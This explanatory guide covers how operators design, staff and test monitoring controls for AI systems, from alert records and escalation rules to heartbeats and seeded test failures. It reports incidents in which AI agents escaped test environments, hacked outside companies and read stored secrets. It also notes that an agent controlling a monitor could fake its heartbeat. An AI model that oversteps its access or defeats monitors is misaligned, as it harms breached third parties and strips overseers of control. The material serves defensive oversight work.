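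People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the fault after they had noticed it, so the difference doesn't show how much more time would have improved their success.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and the result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across all the tasks, people did no better after seeing a visible failure than before.

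Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants more. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed, and success on silent faults rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could account for some of the improvement. Average confidence barely changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people worked with the agent on three set tasks, and the final result was wrong in 16 of 31 attempts. One person ended up with an incorrect food order because they believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart when the browser showed only two.

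The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only twelve participants, the study could not rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, an operator who measured only speed would have considered the display a clear success.

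Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse, but participants felt lost when displays omitted it. A monitor's summary could cause the same problem if it makes an agent's plan sound sensible but omits the step where the agent departed from it.

### What carries over to reading agent transcripts

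Reading a long transcript differs from searching an image in several ways.

| | Laboratory search | Reading an agent's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader looks for | A known kind of object | Often an action that is wrong only in context |
| Time for each item | Often seconds | Minutes or longer |
| Share of items that are real | Usually 1% or more | Sometimes far less |
| Feedback | Often after every decision | Seldom, unless someone rechecks dismissed alerts |
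| Help in finding the problem | Usually none | Often a monitor's explanation or a marked passage |

Reviewers of AI alerts probably also ask for more evidence when real cases are rare, because they too have to decide whether an ambiguous item is real. They probably also tend to stop searching too soon. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes screening, where an image stays in view until the reader moves on, from older experiments on watching for brief signals. A transcript also stays in view, so a reviewer can miss something by giving up before finding it.

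The size of the effect may differ for people who review AI alerts. Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which people became stricter about rare targets only or mainly when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI alerts seldom learn that they dismissed a real failure, so the effect might be weaker for them. But if colleagues keep telling them that their alerts were false, they get a one-sided version of the same feedback, and the effect could be just as strong.

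Rarity cannot explain the misses in the coding experiment, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault and people overlooked most of the silent ones. They ran general checks that could not reveal the fault, or saw evidence of it and misread it. The image searches involve little of this difficulty, because people can recognize a weapon in a suitcase without checking a list of requirements. People reviewing long transcripts for rare failures may face both rarity and this difficulty, but none of these experiments measured the combination or tested people reading alerts that an AI system had ranked.

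The experiments on AI agents also have limits. Their participants checked a task they had just asked an agent to do, whereas a professional reviewer reads a stranger's transcript and already knows that a monitor flagged it. The flag could make the reviewer more careful, unless most flags turn out to be false. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success, which leaves a gap between the research and what people do at work.

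Despite these differences, people in both kinds of experiment often missed failures in the material they reviewed. They missed 30% of rare targets in Wolfe's baggage images and 61% of silent faults in the coding tasks. If reviewers of AI alerts missed failures at these rates, the 27% chance of detection in the earlier example would fall to about 19% or 11%, respectively. The real figure could lie outside that range, and an operator can find its own figure only by testing its reviewers on failures like the ones it expects.

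## How to design a detection control

The bank unintentionally left French conversations unchecked and its complaints queue unread. The drift check's design note never mentioned French, and the team that read the queue disbanded. Such gaps are easier to notice before a failure if each control has a short written record, which needs 13 fields.

| Field | What to write | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
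| Name | A name that no other control shares | Staff confuse two similar checks and believe the wrong one is running |
| Failure covered | One kind of failure, in words a newcomer would understand | People assume the control is broader than it is |
| Workloads in and out of scope | The languages, products, tools and types of run it examines, and those it doesn't | A gap that nobody chose |
| Data source | The records the monitor reads and how many it should receive | A monitor that runs on missing data |
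| Firing condition | The exact rule or threshold, with the version of any model involved | A rule that can't fire, or that nobody can replay later |
| Expected alerts a week | A normal number for each workload | An unreadable queue, or a silence that staff mistake for good news |
| Owner and deputy | A named person or staffed role, and a substitute | Alerts and faults that are nobody's job |
| Destination | The pager, queue or sample that receives the alert | An alert sent to an abandoned address |
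| Time limit for first reading | The latest time by which someone must open the alert | An alert that someone opens after the harm is done |
| Escalation steps | Who comes next, when, and by which channel | An unanswered alert, or one that goes to the wrong team |
| Authority to stop the system | Who may stop what without asking | Someone who sees the danger but can't act |
| Next test date | A date, and changes that bring it forward | A control that broke months ago |
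| Conditions for retirement | When the control may end, and who decides | Someone switches it off while others still rely on it |

People are probably most likely to skip the out-of-scope entry. Nobody can list every failure that a control will miss, but an operator knows which languages, products and types of run its system handles, and can mark each one as covered or not. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on internal coding work. A list of its workloads would have shown that the hacking tests weren't covered, and somebody would have had to decide whether to leave them that way.

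Records take time to write and keep up to date. An operator with hundreds of monitors could start with the ones meant to catch its most harmful failures.

### Palantir's template

Security teams already write documents of this kind. Palantir's *Alerting and Detection Strategy Framework* is a template with ten headings: goal, categorisation, strategy abstract, technical context, blind spots and assumptions, false positives, priority, validation, response, and additional resources. MISP, an open-source project for sharing information about security threats, has turned these headings into a standard data format.

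One of Palantir's worked examples looks for suspicious changes to the settings that a Windows computer uses when it starts. It gives four kinds of change a high priority and a fifth a medium priority, warns that developers sometimes make such changes legitimately, and includes a command that triggers the alert. Under blind spots, it explains that the control works only if the computer logs its settings and forwards the log, and the central system indexes it.

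Two of Palantir's headings would improve the 13-field record. A list of known false alarms helps a reader judge an alert quickly, and response instructions explain what to check. At the bank, the website team sent the complaints ticket back because the website showed the correct price. An instruction to compare the assistant's answer with the price list might have prevented the team from sending it back. The bank could attach the list and the instructions as notes for whoever reads the alert.

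Palantir's worked examples have no field for an owner, a reading deadline, the expected number of alerts or conditions for retirement. They include the instruction "escalate to a security incident" but name no one to contact. This may work within one security team that already has a duty rota. It is riskier for AI failures, because the alert may have to pass between product, research and security staff who share no rota.

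Another example records no false positives in testing or live use, but omits how often the rule fired. A rule that never fires also has no false positives, so the expected number of alerts is worth recording separately.

*CTI Fusion Playbook Templates* (Boston, 2026) provides a one-page "alert contract" that covers some of what Palantir omits. It records which team owns each alert, when to escalate it and how often to retest it.

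### Why the owner should be a person or a staffed role

A team is a weak owner because each member can assume that someone else is reading the queue, and the whole team can disband, as the bank's did. Naming one person solves the first problem, but people take holidays and change jobs. The best owner to list is usually a role covered by a rota, plus the name of whoever holds it now.

A role is staffed only if the rota names someone for every hour when the control's alerts need a response. If a control is supposed to page someone at 3 am on a Sunday and nobody is on duty, it has no owner at that hour, even if the owner field contains a job title.

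The owner makes sure that the monitor still receives its data, that tests happen on time, and that somebody reads every alert, though it doesn't have to be the owner. They need enough authority to get a broken data feed repaired or a bad threshold changed. *Guidance for AI adoption*, from the Australian government, asks organisations to define the authority and competencies of each accountable person, and to include contractors and outside suppliers when they document who is accountable.

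A control is more likely to end up without an owner when suppliers are involved. If a partner runs an evaluation, both companies may hold logs that each expects the other to read. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners. An operator should name one of its own staff as the control's owner, even when a partner's staff read the alerts.

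### Choosing a page, a daily queue or a weekly sample

An alert can page someone immediately, wait in a queue until the next working day, or go into a pool from which someone reads a weekly sample, which leaves most alerts unread. The choice depends mainly on how much worse the failure would get before the next scheduled reading, and on whether the person reading the alert could do anything about it sooner.

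An agent that has escaped its test environment justifies paging someone, as long as that person can stop it. There is no point in waking someone who can only wait for a colleague to arrive on Monday. A wrong bank fee can usually wait for the daily queue because the bank can identify the affected customers and correct the mistake.

A weekly sample suits failures that are individually minor but common, such as a model becoming too flattering, but it is a poor way to find rare, serious ones. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 conversations a week, 100 of them because of the same fault. Someone who reads 50 of the flagged conversations at random has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one of those 100. If only one of the 1,000 flags points to a serious failure, the chance of seeing it is 5%.

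One monitor can send different alerts to different places. It might page someone when an agent reaches the internet, and add an alert to the daily queue when an agent repeatedly tries and fails to reach it.

After an incident, operators are tempted to turn more alerts into pages because they fear leaving the next serious failure in a queue. They can resist this by limiting needless pages to, for example, two per person a month. If needless pages exceed the limit, the owner has to improve the least precise rule or move its alerts to the queue.

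### What happens when nobody answers

Suppose three people are paged in turn, each with ten minutes to answer, and each misses one page in ten. If their misses were independent, all three would miss one alert in 1,000. But if the paging tool itself fails for one alert in 200, about six alerts in 1,000 will go unanswered, and adding a fourth person would barely help. Using a different channel for a later step, such as a phone call from a separate system, would help much more. In Wu's nine-hour outage, one quiet-hours filter blocked two notification channels, so the second channel also has to have settings independent of the first one's.

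If the last person alerted doesn't answer, the software has to let the activity continue, restrict it or stop it. Letting it continue is reasonable when the harm is small and easy to reverse. If an agent could do lasting damage, the software should by default stop it, or at least cut off its access to other systems. The countdown to this default action should end only when a person deliberately accepts the alert, because otherwise an automatic acknowledgement could cancel the stop.

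Someone may respond to an alert and still be unable to act. In *Control, Ownership, Perspective*, Martin discusses three cases in which AI agents hacked systems without being asked to, including one at the UK's AI Security Institute. Nobody was watching the agents in real time, and Martin doubts that anyone watching could have stopped them.

The record should include how to stop the system as well as who is allowed to stop it. An engineer with permission to stop a run also needs access to the tool that does it, including from home at night. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test.

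### OpenAI's escalation path

OpenAI rewrote its own escalation rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. As OpenAI described them in August 2026, they work as follows:

1. A chain-of-thought monitor identifies concerning activity, and the system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour of the day or night.
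3. The people paged may end the experiment.
4. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
5. If nobody answers within a short period, software will end the evaluation. OpenAI was still building this step.

Under the fourth step, anyone who wants to continue after an alert must show that the alert is false. The on-call staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June could not have shown this, because the port sweep was real.

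Staff could still weaken the rule by calling an alert false when they mean it is accurate but harmless. This would be easy in a hacking test, where agents are supposed to attack systems. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that require escalation, if specific enough, would leave staff less room to dismiss an accurate alert.

The alert of 19 July, which came at 12:03, gives a rough idea of how much time these rules could save. If notification and assessment had each taken the full 30 minutes, staff would have had to order a pause by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. Staff actually began stopping the tests at 17:37.

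However, ordering a pause doesn't stop the agents immediately. In the incident that OpenAI's monitor caught in September, stopping the run took two and a half hours from the start of human review. With the same delay on 19 July, a review that began at 12:33 would have stopped the agents at 15:03, 20 minutes after they had read the secrets. On these figures, faster shutdown could matter more than shortening either 30-minute limit. OpenAI is developing tools that let responders halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task.

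OpenAI also plans to specify who may isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The restart decision went badly in July. The published rules do not define what counts as conclusive evidence that an alert is false, so much will depend on how strictly staff interpret that standard.

### Weighing needless stops against delay

A rule that favours stopping will sometimes stop a system that was working properly. Suppose staff need some time to investigate an alert and must decide whether to let the system run meanwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *D* the harm the failure would do during the investigation, and *S* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping first has the lower expected cost if:

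*p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *D*)

If stopping a hacking test for an hour wastes $5,000 of computing, and an hour of undetected escape would do $500,000 of harm on average, staff should stop the test whenever the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. This means accepting up to 99 false alarms for each real escape.

For the bank, switching off the whole assistant for half a day might cost $2,000 in extra phone calls, while half a day of wrong French fee quotes might do $500 of harm. Switching off the assistant before investigating would make sense only if the alert had more than an 80% chance of being real. But switching off just the French answer about that one fee might cost only $50, which lowers the threshold to about 9%. In the 90-day test, 25% of the French alerts were real, so the engineer should switch off that one answer before investigating and leave the rest of the assistant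 running.

Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. That risk is a good reason to build ways of stopping only the affected part of a system. The institute proposes assessing AI systems on whether operators can see what the systems are doing and contain them.

The calculation is only as accurate as its estimates, and *D* is especially uncertain for harms that have never happened. It also omits some drawbacks of frequent stops. Staff may begin to restart runs without checking them properly, or press for a higher threshold. Stopping a system that does protective work, such as blocking fraud, can also cause harm.

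A control that stops an agent should also preserve the evidence where possible, by freezing the agent and saving its environment so that investigators can examine what the agent was doing. If the environment is deleted, they may be unable to explain the alert.

### The bank's completed record

By mid-April 2026, the bank has extended its drift check to French and written this record.

| Field | Entry |
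|---|---|
| Name | Fee quote check, English and French |
| Failure covered | The assistant quotes a fee that differs from the bank's price list |
| Workloads in and out of scope | In: all website and app conversations in English or French, and every fee on the price list. Out: phone calls, other languages, and wrong advice about who qualifies for a fee waiver |
| Data source | The previous day's transcripts, and the price list as it stood at the time of each conversation |
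| Firing condition | Any mismatch, with one alert per fee, language and day. Also a separate alert if the check has not finished by 7 am, or has received fewer than 98% of the day's conversations in either language |
| Expected alerts a week | Two in English and one in French |
| Owner and deputy | The assistant's lead engineer, currently Anne Roy. Deputy: the payments engineer, currently Luc Martel |
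| Destination | The assistant team's alert queue, which the engineer on duty reads each working morning |
| Time limit for first reading | 11 am on the day the alert arrives, or on the next working day if it arrives at a weekend |
| Escalation steps | If the alert is still unread at 11 am, software phones the deputy. At 1 pm it phones the product manager. At 3 pm it switches off answers about that fee in that language and gives customers a link to the price list |
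| Authority to stop the system | The engineer on duty or the deputy may switch off any fee answer without approval. The product manager may stop the whole assistant, and must approve any restart |
| Next test date | 15 July 2026, or sooner if the model, the supported languages or the format of the price list changes |
| Conditions for retirement | The assistant stops answering fee questions, or a replacement has run beside this check for 30 days. The product manager signs and tells the complaints team |

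The check uses the price list in effect during each conversation because the bank sometimes changes a fee during the day. If the check used the next morning's list, it would flag answers that were correct when the assistant gave them.

The check counts conversations separately in each language because alert counts are slow to show that one language has dropped out. If French conversations stopped arriving, total alerts would fall from about three a week to two, which nobody would find strange. Even a separate count of French alerts would take a while to look suspicious. If they normally arrive at random, averaging one a week, about one four-week period in 55 will have none. The conversation count would reveal the missing data the next morning.

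The record also lets the bank calculate how long a failure can last if nobody responds. A wrong fee that first appears just after midnight on a Wednesday triggers an alert at 7 am on Thursday, and the software switches off the answer at 3 pm, 39 hours after the failure began. If it first appears just after midnight on a Friday, the alert arrives on Saturday but the answer stays on until 3 pm on Monday, 87 hours after the failure began. If that is too long, the bank can let the software switch off the answer at weekends too, without asking anyone to work on a Saturday.

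The check can't detect errors in the price list. Complaints might reveal them, so the bank should keep the complaints queue, give it a separate record, and tell the person who reads it to look for these errors.

### The American key practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions. The document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with limited human supervision. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

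The practices centre on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the operator's rules or safeguards. They also cover near misses. The table condenses a summary in The National Law Review.

| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1 and 2) | Limit what agents can reach, define levels of severity, run drills, open a channel for reports from outsiders, and bring in independent auditors |
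| Detect (3 and 4) | Define what each agent may do. Monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and test the monitors by attacking them |
| Respond (5 and 6) | Preserve evidence, shut down affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, and revoke any credentials that agents have accessed |
| Recover (7) | Before restarting, confirm that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work and that the improved controls would have caught the incident |
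| Report (8 to 10) | Notify affected parties, meet legal duties to report to government, and share information publicly where appropriate |

Operators should also have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This is valuable because a failed monitor produces no alerts, just like one that has found nothing. Such a policy requires operators to act when they lose the monitor, even without an alert.

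How quickly an operator should respond to the loss of a monitor depends on the activity. A hacking test with its safeguards switched off should pause within minutes, while the bank's assistant can safely run for a day without its fee check. Pausing at every outage can also be expensive. If a monitor drops out briefly twice a day, a training run would stop about 60 times a month, so the operator might first switch to a backup monitor.

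Restarting deserves more caution than stopping. The agencies want organisations to start or resume such work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Johnson (2026) adds in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that executives should first learn what the risks are. The bank's record applies the same principle on a small scale. The engineer on duty, acting alone, can switch off an answer but needs the product manager to restore it.

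Johnson reads the practices as a warning against relying only on AI to monitor other AI, but the passage he quotes is only about testing controls with both people and AI systems before using them. The broader worry is still reasonable. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies also recommend that people verify the key facts of an incident and that investigators cross-check those facts with a model from a different family.

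In TechRadar, Mitiga's chief operating officer criticises the practices for neglecting the organisations that agents break into. He says about half of the roughly 30 incidents that AI companies had disclosed affected an outside party. None of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time, so none was part of the document's main audience.

The agencies ask AI companies to accept reports from affected third parties, to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, and to share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' responders. But notification helps only after the AI company has noticed the incident, so a fairer criticism is that the practices give outsiders little help in detecting an intrusion themselves.

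Mitiga's executive also points out that the recommended monitoring layers omit identity, meaning the accounts, permissions and access tokens an agent uses. The Hugging Face incident supports his point, since the alert that led OpenAI to discover its role concerned unusual account activity. An outside organisation often has no access to the agent's reasoning or host computer, so its own account records may be the best evidence it has.

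Those records may be deleted before they are needed. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, according to the same article, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. An organisation that deletes its records after 90 days would have had less than a week to save them after OpenAI's notice, and would have lost the earliest ones before Google's confirmation.

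The official definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. That exclusion may be sensible for classifying incidents afterwards, but it would be a bad condition for triggering alerts. When an agent starts deleting files, the monitor can't be expected to determine whether prompt injection was the cause before it alerts anyone.

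The practices are of limited use for ordinary failures like the bank's. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main incident response guide and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. NIST has set no deadline for it.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 72 applies to providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must have a documented plan for monitoring the system after release, and collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life.

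Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would be long enough to test a proposed alert on 90 days of past activity.

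The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to track and report serious incidents, have applied since August 2025.

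For high-risk systems, Article 73 normally gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so they don't limit how long an alert can sit unread, and the Act sets no separate deadline for opening alerts. A European bank with a similar fee-quoting assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because quoting a fee is not one of the listed uses, so it would have to choose its own deadlines.

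## How to test a control and keep it working

The bank's record describes what its fee check should do and sets the next test for 15 July 2026. The test must show whether the check still works as described, and each kind of gap needs a different test.

| Possible gap | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Absent control | Compare the known failures with the list of controls | A failure with no control beside it |
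| Control that failed to fire because the monitor stopped | Heartbeat | The signal stops |
| Control that failed to fire although the monitor was running | Seeded test | No alert about the planted failure |
| Unreviewed alert | Seeded test, followed until someone opens the alert | Nobody opens it in time |
| Response failure | Seeded test, followed until someone makes a decision | The reader dismisses the alert or sends it to the wrong team |

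Replaying an old failure can also show that a rule works, but it leaves out the people who have to respond.

### Finding absent controls

An operator can look for missing controls with a grid that lists known failures down the side and workloads along the top. Each cell contains the name of the control that covers that failure in that workload, or of whoever decided to do without one. Known failures can come from the operator's own incidents, complaints and near misses, and from other companies' published cases. For example, after reading about Anthropic's hacking tests, an operator could add "a sealed test environment can reach the internet" and ask which control covers this in tests run by partners.

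The list of workloads shouldn't depend on memory. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 left out its contractors' feedback platforms, so a grid based on that report would have left them out too. Invoices from model suppliers and lists of access keys may reveal systems that nobody mentioned.

A filled cell shows only that someone believes a control exists. Checking that it works takes a heartbeat and a seeded test.

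### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a regular signal that distinguishes a monitor that has stopped from one that has found nothing wrong. Users of Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring program, create one with an alert that always fires:

1. The operator writes a rule whose condition is always true.
2. Prometheus evaluates the rule and passes the alert to Alertmanager, the component that sends notifications.
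3. Alertmanager keeps sending the alert to a service outside the operator's own systems.
4. If the alert stops arriving, the outside service notifies someone through its own channel.

*Watchdog*, Prometheus Operator's guide to a ready-made version of this alert, lists a misconfigured Alertmanager, bad credentials, a wrong address and firewalls as possible reasons the alert doesn't arrive. Any of these could also block a real alert.

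The last step has to happen outside the system because the operator's software may be unable to report its own failure. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* points out that a second internal monitor may also be faulty, Alertmanager may be down, or the whole organisation may have lost its internet connection. The bank's record calls for an alert if the fee check has not finished by 7 am. If the server that runs the check also sends this alert, an overnight crash will prevent both. A safer design would have the check send a "finished" message to an outside timer, which phones the deputy if no message has arrived by 7 am.

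A heartbeat is of little use unless something reacts when it stops. *Always Firing Alerts*, a page in the database company Yellowbrick's product documentation, describes a heartbeat sent to a "null receiver" to avoid unnecessary noise. With this setting alone, an engineer checking the active alerts might notice that the heartbeat had stopped, but nobody would be notified.

Heartbeats also test only the path they travel. In a planning ticket, the software company Red Hat describes users who ask Prometheus to monitor new machines without giving it the permissions it needs. Prometheus then gets no data from those machines, and the warnings appear only in logs that people easily miss. The always-firing alert doesn't use that data, so it would keep firing. Wu's 67 empty checks ran on schedule, so they could have sent normal heartbeats for months.

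An AI agent that gained control of the monitor's computer might stop the monitor but keep sending its heartbeat. An operator can make this harder by having the outside service send the monitor a new example to judge each time, so that a correct reply depends on the monitor working.

### Following a seeded failure to a decision

A seeded test plants a harmless imitation of a failure in live activity. It should enter at the same point as real activity, so it passes through the same filters, logs and routing. The bank could add an imaginary product, hidden from customers, to its price list and put a different fee for it in the assistant's reference files. An employee would then ask about the product from a test account, and the fee check should raise an alert the next morning.

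Suppose a larger operator plants 30 failures over two weeks and follows each one.

| Stage | Seeds that got this far | Lost since the previous stage | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 30 | | |
| Flagged by the monitor | 27 | 3 | Control that failed to fire |
| Opened in time | 18 | 9 | Unreviewed alert |
| Recognised as a failure | 15 | 3 | Response failure |
| Passed to someone who can stop the system | 14 | 1 | Response failure |

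The monitor caught 90% of the seeds, but only 47% of all seeds (14) reached someone who could act. If the other stages performed as before, a perfect monitor would raise that count to about 16, while opening every alert in time would raise it to 21.

Reviewers should know that some alerts are seeds but not which ones. Someone outside the review team keeps the list, and the software identifies a seed only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. The person with the list has to be available whenever a seed is live, so that a test doesn't shut down a real service or prompt a call to the police. Occasional drills can include the shutdown itself. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that cover detection as well as response.

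### How much 30 seeds can show

If a monitor flags 27 of 30 seeds, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 98%. A monitor with a true recall of 73% would flag 27 or more seeds only about one time in 40, and one with a true recall of 98% would flag 27 or fewer about as rarely. If the monitor flagged 270 of 300 seeds, the interval would narrow to about 86% to 93%.

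Both intervals assume that the seeds are independent and representative of the failures the control is meant to catch. Thirty versions of the same wrong fee would be a poor test of how well a monitor detects other mistakes.

Checking whether a monitor works at all takes far fewer seeds. A monitor with 90% recall would miss three independent seeds in a row only once in 1,000 tries, so three misses almost certainly mean something has broken.

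Small declines are harder to detect. If the monitor flags 27 of 30 seeds before an update and 24 after it, the drop could easily be due to chance. If both tests use the same seeds, the control's owner can examine the ones that the monitor used to catch but now misses, and see whether the update explains the misses.

### Sampling the activity that nobody flagged

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions can also reveal missed failures. If a share *p* of these sessions contains a failure, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is:

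(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 0.1% of sessions fail, a sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no failures, which gives the limit of one in 1,000 mentioned earlier. With a million sessions a day, there could be up to about 1,000 failures a day even if the sample is clean. This assumes that the readers notice every failure. If they noticed only 39%, as participants did with silent faults in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the limit would rise to about 2,600 a day.

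In the earlier example of a million daily sessions, the monitor misses one failure a day. Reviewers would need to read about three million unflagged sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing one such failure. Five people reading a combined 300 sessions a day would take 27 years.

Sampling works much better for common failures. The retailer's assistant gave the wrong refund period in 0.5% of conversations, so a random sample of 600 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of those conversations. The same five people could read that sample in two days.

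Sampling is therefore better suited to common failures, and seeding to rare ones. An operator worried mainly about rare failures should still read some unflagged activity, because it may reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant.

Seeding helps estimate how often real failures happen, though it can't show this on its own. If reviewers confirm nine real failures a day and the monitor's recall is 90%, there are probably about ten a day in total. If that recall was measured with 30 seeds, the uncertainty in it widens the estimate to between 9 and 12 a day, before allowing for daily variation.

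### Planted threats in airport screening

Validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use are still at an early stage, according to NIST (2026). Airports have used seeding for much longer. Their threat image projection systems add stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. QinetiQ has supported Britain's programme for more than 20 years, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

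*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. The planted images were therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstated how well the screeners would detect real threats.

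One reason is that planted threats can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. About a third showed an item in a physically odd position or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

However, an artificial appearance seems to matter less than an easy setting. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a later experiment with 83 screeners, estimated that removing badly aligned items would lower the detection rate by about one percentage point. Leaving out the least cluttered bags lowered it by about ten. For AI systems, this suggests that a planted failure with slightly unnatural wording may be less misleading than one in a short, tidy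 transcript. Operators should put some planted failures in long sessions full of legitimate work.

Seeds also become less informative as people get used to them. At Buser's airport, the average detection rate rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they had seen the images before. With most scores near the top, screeners became harder to tell apart, and the number of images needed per person for a minimally reliable score rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when average detection approaches 90%.

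A reviewer of AI alerts who receives two seeds a week would need almost a year to reach even 93 seeds, so an operator should not rank or penalise individuals on a few months of results. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling results to get a large enough sample. To judge a control, an operator usually needs the team's pooled score anyway.

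A testing programme can have its own detection gap. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report to Congress on the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), found that nearly 14% of US airports had submitted no results from planted images in 2013. On some new X-ray machines, software problems had kept the image-planting feature off for an extended period. A few airports may have had no flights to screen. But the TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had sent its results, so it could not easily tell whether an airport had not run the tests or had not reported the results. It later acted on GAO's recommendation to ensure complete reporting.

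### Whether seeds are realistic enough

The airport evidence supports the objection that seeded cases differ from real failures. An operator can still use seeded cases to learn that a monitor is broken, that one shift reads alerts later than another, or that performance has fallen since the last test. But the operator should treat recall measured on seeded cases as probably higher than recall on real failures.

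Real failures found through complaints or audits offer a rough check on the seeds. If the monitor flagged 90% of seeds but only four of ten such failures, the seeds are probably too easy. The comparison can somewhat understate the monitor's detection rate for real failures, because those it caught early may never have led to a complaint. The operator can turn the six missed failures into new seeds and ask someone who did not design the monitor to write others.

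Seeds should also cover more than one kind of failure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. When the researchers planted extra examples of one letter, people got better at finding it without raising more false alarms, but they got no better at finding the other. A team that sees only planted data leaks may similarly get no better at noticing an agent that deletes files.

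Knowing about the seeds can cause mistakes too. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat. A reviewer of AI alerts might instead dismiss a real failure as another test. Hiding which alerts are seeds until the reviewer has made a decision reduces both risks, provided reviewers must follow the full procedure every time.

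### Whether seeds are worth the reviewers' time

Measuring a control takes little of the reviewers' time. If the operator plants 30 failures over ten working days and the monitor flags 27, reviewers receive an average of 2.7 extra alerts a day. At eight minutes each, these take about 22 minutes a day out of the five reviewers' combined 40 hours, or less than 1%.

Using seeds to keep reviewers alert takes up more of their time, because it requires many more seeds. Suppose reviewers can read 300 alerts a day from an overfull queue, and 30 of those are now seeds. They can then read only 270 others, so the number of real failures they open falls from 2.7 to about 2.4 a day. In one of the letter-search experiments, planted targets raised detection of the other targets from 68% to about 76%. An improvement of that size would almost exactly offset the lost reading time, so the operator would be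 no better off.

The benefit might be smaller in practice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes simulated breast screening in which planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. People found more targets but also seem to have raised more false alarms. In the first of two experiments, they took 23 seconds instead of 14 to decide that an image was clear.

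An operator with a full queue should therefore plant just enough failures to measure the control and spend the remaining time on real alerts. Planting more is easier to justify when reviewers have spare time.
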